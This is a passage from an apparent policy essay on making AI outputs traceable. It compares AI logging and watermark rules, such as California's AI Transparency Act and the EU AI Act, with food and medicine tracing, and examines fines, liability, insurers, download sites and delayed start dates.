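Golan and colleagues see this variation as a sign of efficiency, though they accept that firms may trace less than society needs. Their evidence that the systems worked well is limited, because the interviews were informal, the researchers generally didn't check firms' records, and the firms they visited were probably average or better. A system that is efficient for the firm paying for it can also be of little use to an investigator. Five years later, the US health department's watchdog could trace only five of 40 groceries.

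AI companies have little financial reason to keep all the records needed to trace an output. To bill a customer, a company that hosts a model needs to know which account made a request and how much computing it used. But it can delete the text of the answer a month later without losing any revenue.

Liability discourages firms from keeping records, but it is also one way that tracing makes products safer. *Traceability, Liability, and Incentives for Food Safety and Quality* (Pouliot and Sumner, 2008) models a chain of farms, marketing firms and consumers in which either the farms or the marketers can make food unsafe. In the model, when something outside the firms' control improves tracing, their liability costs rise and they supply safer food. Poor tracing between consumers and marketers also weakens the farms' incentives, because a claim has to be traced to a marketer before it can be traced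 to a farm.

The same would happen in the pharmacy case. If customers could prove their claims against the pharmacy half the time, and the pharmacy could then prove its own claim against the software firm half the time, the software firm would expect to pay for only a quarter of the harm it caused. Pouliot and Sumner's result is theoretical and takes the improvement in tracing as given, so it explains why a government might want better records but not why a firm would keep them voluntarily.

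### Fines

A fine deters a firm only if the expected fine exceeds what the firm saves by breaking the rule. In the first row of the table, the firm saves $450,000 a year. If inspectors caught one offender in ten each year, the fine would have to exceed $4.5 million. In the second row, the firm saves $75,000, so at the same detection rate a fine of just over $750,000 would be enough. Stricter courts and fines therefore work better together than separately.

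California's AI Transparency Act, which requires hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio, relies on daily penalties. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) set them at $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately for AI companies, large platforms and makers of cameras and recorders. A violation lasting a full year would cost about $1.8 million, which a leading AI company could easily afford but a hobbyist could not. The EU's AI Act scales its maximum fines to the offender's size. For most breaches by providers, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, except that small firms face the lower of the two.

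A city attorney can detect a missing mark by generating a picture and checking it herself. But nobody outside a company can see that a log entry is missing, so daily fines suit marks better than logs.

The 2025 law also lets the state's Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsels sue, and recover their legal costs if they win, so enforcement doesn't depend on a single office. Injured people often have the strongest reason to sue, but they mostly can't sue under laws of this kind. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), only one of the AI and privacy bills it reviews from the 2026 session gives victims a new right to sue, and that right covers children harmed by companion chatbots.

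### Buyers and insurers

A buyer can notice a missing record at the time of sale and refuse the goods. American medicines law bars wholesalers from accepting a pack unless the seller supplies its transaction record. In September 2018, a few months after the Yuma romaine outbreak, Walmart gave its suppliers of leafy greens a year to join a shared digital system that could trace produce back to the farm. Golan and colleagues had already found that buyers in every sector they studied were relying more on contracts to secure tracing, with outside auditors checking that suppliers kept their promises.

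Refusing to buy without proper records works best when the buyer is large and can tell a good record from a bad one. Safe Chain's customers, for example, received false paperwork with their HIV drugs. A single pharmacy has little power to bargain with a major model company, though a national chain or a hospital group might have enough.

AI buyers don't always want records, either. A hospital may choose a host because it stores no conversations. The pharmacy has a better reason to insist on records, since it may need them to recover compensation from the software firm. Its contract could require the firm to keep each log entry for several years and hand it over after an incident. The pharmacy would still need someone to check that the firm complied, and independent AI auditors might eventually do that. WilmerHale reports that California has become the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia,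 to set up a framework for such auditors.

Insurers could reward good records with lower premiums, but only if the records save them money. In the first row of the table, logs raise the insurer's expected payout from $100,000 to $450,000, so it would prefer the firm to keep none. With both changes in place, logs reduce the expected payout from $475,000 to $225,000, and the insurer could offer a discount larger than the cost of the logs. Liability insurance therefore tends to reinforce whatever incentive the courts have created. The customer's health insurer would want the logs in either case, because it could use them to recover the cost of her hospital stay.

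Insurers have so far taken two approaches. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion gives a firm more reason to avoid accidents but little reason to keep logs, since a firm with perfect records loses its cover too. In 2025 the start-up Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, began selling cover for AI systems that perform worse than they did when first assessed by the insurer. This encourages record-keeping, because a policyholder would find it hard to claim for a decline without measurements from before and after. It is too early to know how many firms will change their habits in response to either approach.

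### Gatekeepers

A government can also put duties on companies that others depend on, such as model licensors and download sites. California's Act originally required an AI company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer had disabled the hidden marks. The rule applied for less than two months before the amendment of 30 September 2026 replaced it.

Under the new text, published by CalMatters, the company has 72 hours to either end the customer's permission to use the system or send the customer a notice. A customer who receives a notice has 96 hours to restore the marks or stop using the system, and must report which it did. If the customer does neither or sends no report, the company must tell the Attorney General, but the text sets no deadline for doing so. So an offender can have seven days after discovery, compared with four under the old rule, but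 the state may learn the offender's name.

The change followed a dispute over open-source software. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs objected that open-source licences are meant to be permanent, so that people can build on shared code without fear of losing it. They also pointed out that the Act already applies directly to developers who modify and deploy a system. Kühn (2026), writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, replied that GitHub had misdescribed how these licences work and that the AI systems in question weren't open source.

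WITNESS (2026), a group that helps people record and preserve video evidence, defended revocation as the only tool that could stop a licensee who strips out the marks. It compared the rule to the GPL, a common open-source licence that ends if a user breaks the licence's terms. The comparison is only partly right, because for revocation to work the same way, an AI company would first have to write the marking duty into its licence. If the Act already binds the licensee directly, revocation isn't the only tool, though it may well be faster than a lawsuit.

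From 1 January 2027, sites that offer model weights or code for download may not "knowingly" provide a system that fails to add the required marks. The definition of these sites has no minimum size, so it covers a university's download page as well as Hugging Face. Because the September amendment brought small AI companies under the Act, the sites' duty also covers models from small developers. The 2025 penalty clause doesn't list these sites among the parties for whom each day counts as a new violation, so their financial risk is harder to estimate.

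The licensing and download rules both apply only to companies that know about a violation, and the amended Act states that AI companies needn't monitor their licensees. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that legal duties should reflect what each party actually knows and controls. Limiting duties this way is fair to a volunteer who can't follow what strangers do with her code, but it also gives companies a reason not to look for violations, much as liability gives them a reason not to keep logs.

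A narrow duty to look for violations could reduce that problem. For example, a site could run each uploaded image model once and check the image it generates for a mark. The check would miss some violations and wrongly flag some honest developers, because the mark often comes from separate software rather than the model's weights. It would still be better than waiting for complaints.

### Small firms, foreign hosts and empty paperwork

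Logging costs don't shrink in proportion to a firm's size. Even after both changes, a firm a tenth as large that has a 0.5% chance of the same incident but still pays $100,000 for logs expects to pay $122,500 in total with logs and $47,500 without them. If its assets are worth $1 million, a $10 million claim deters it no more than a $1 million claim would.

Shared services can reduce the cost of compliance. California lets an AI company meet its duty to provide a checking tool by directing users to someone else's, and a host could similarly sell log storage with the model. Exempting some companies is simpler but leaves a gap, as the exemption for small American pharmacies does.

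Slater describes an exemption that seems to work. California requires operating systems to collect users' ages, but after protests lawmakers exempted anyone who distributes software under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. The rule still covers most consumers, because they use systems such as Windows or iOS. A similar exemption for AI models would do more damage to tracing, because people who want to avoid identification could choose the exempt models.

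Strict rules may also drive developers and download sites away. In July 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, blocked British visitors, saying it couldn't comply with the UK's online safety law. Developers who dislike California's rule could move their models from Hugging Face to a foreign site or a file-sharing network. Most of them probably won't, because they want to reach the users on the main sites. The rule could therefore cover most popular models but miss those whose developers most want to avoid being identified.

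The developers who stay may comply only on paper. A site could ask every uploader to tick a box confirming that the model adds marks, which would protect the site without giving investigators any information. Many modified models on Hugging Face already have automatically generated documentation.

A test of whether a company can trace its products is harder to evade than a check of its documents. Golan and colleagues recommend mock recalls, in which a firm has to show that it can find and remove supposedly contaminated food within a set time. Each firm can still design its own records. For AI, a regulator's staff could use a chatbot unannounced, save the answers, and a month later give the company 24 hours to identify the version and account behind each one. Because the staff would know which account they had used and when, they could spot some false records as well as missing ones. If a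 company failed one trace in ten, asking it to trace 22 answers would have about a 90% chance of exposing at least one failure (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90).

### Why start dates slip

Governments have postponed all four of the rules below, but by very different lengths of time.

| Rule | Original start | Latest start | Longest delay | Does it work if only one firm complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic tracing of US medicines | November 2023 | November 2027, for small pharmacies | 4 years | No |
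| US lot codes for high-risk foods | January 2026 | July 2028 | 30 months | No |
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk AI | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months | Partly |
| California's marks on AI media | January 2026 | August 2026 | 7 months | Yes |

The longest delays affect rules that need every firm in a chain to take part. A food distributor's lot codes are of little use if the packer never sent any, whereas an AI company can mark its own images without help. Four cases can't prove that the need for every firm to take part caused the delays, since the rules also differ in cost and in the strength of the industries that opposed them. The EU's delay also occurred because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready.

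Firms may plausibly delay building a tracing system because they doubt that others will be ready. Suppose that five firms form a chain, and that a system costs each firm $100,000 and is worth $200,000 to it only if the other four are also ready. If a firm thinks each of the others has a 90% chance of being ready, the chance that all four are is about 66%, and the system is worth $131,000 on average. If it lowers its estimate to 80%, the chance falls to 41% and the value to $82,000, so it waits. This gives the others a reason to wait too. If a regulator then postpones the deadline because few firms are ready, firms learn to expect another postponement, and those that spent money to be on time are penalised.

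The European system for medicine packs started on schedule in 2019, before many manufacturers had connected. Five years later, nearly all pharmacies were connected and false alarms had become far less common, though for a long period an alarm often led to nothing. The United States waited for firms to be ready, and its small pharmacies are still exempt. The two systems differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the European experience suggests that a rule can start before the whole chain is connected.

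### Parties with nothing to gain

Fines, lawsuits and contracts work on people who can be identified and have something to lose. Neither was true of the operator of the MJ Rathbun agent. Without records, Scott Shambaugh had almost no chance of suing the operator, and keeping records could only have raised that chance. A court can't hold missing logs against a defendant nobody can name. The same is true of many resellers of model access whose owners don't identify themselves.

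Pressure on operators with no known address has to come through the companies whose services they need, such as those that host models, rent out servers or process payments. These companies have known addresses, and they can demand proof of identity before they open an account. An operator who runs an open-weight model on a home computer needs fewer of these services.

A software firm that is about to close has no reason to preserve its logs. Once it closes, nobody will be there to pay for storing them or answer requests for them, unless its contracts gave someone else a copy.

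Golan and colleagues find that no food company has an incentive to watch for illness among people who have already bought and eaten the food. Governments partly fill this gap by monitoring foodborne disease. In the pharmacy case, nobody has much reason to check whether customers who asked about doses later went to hospital. If the doctor who treats an overdose doesn't ask where the patient got the dosage information, nobody will start a trace, however good the logs are.
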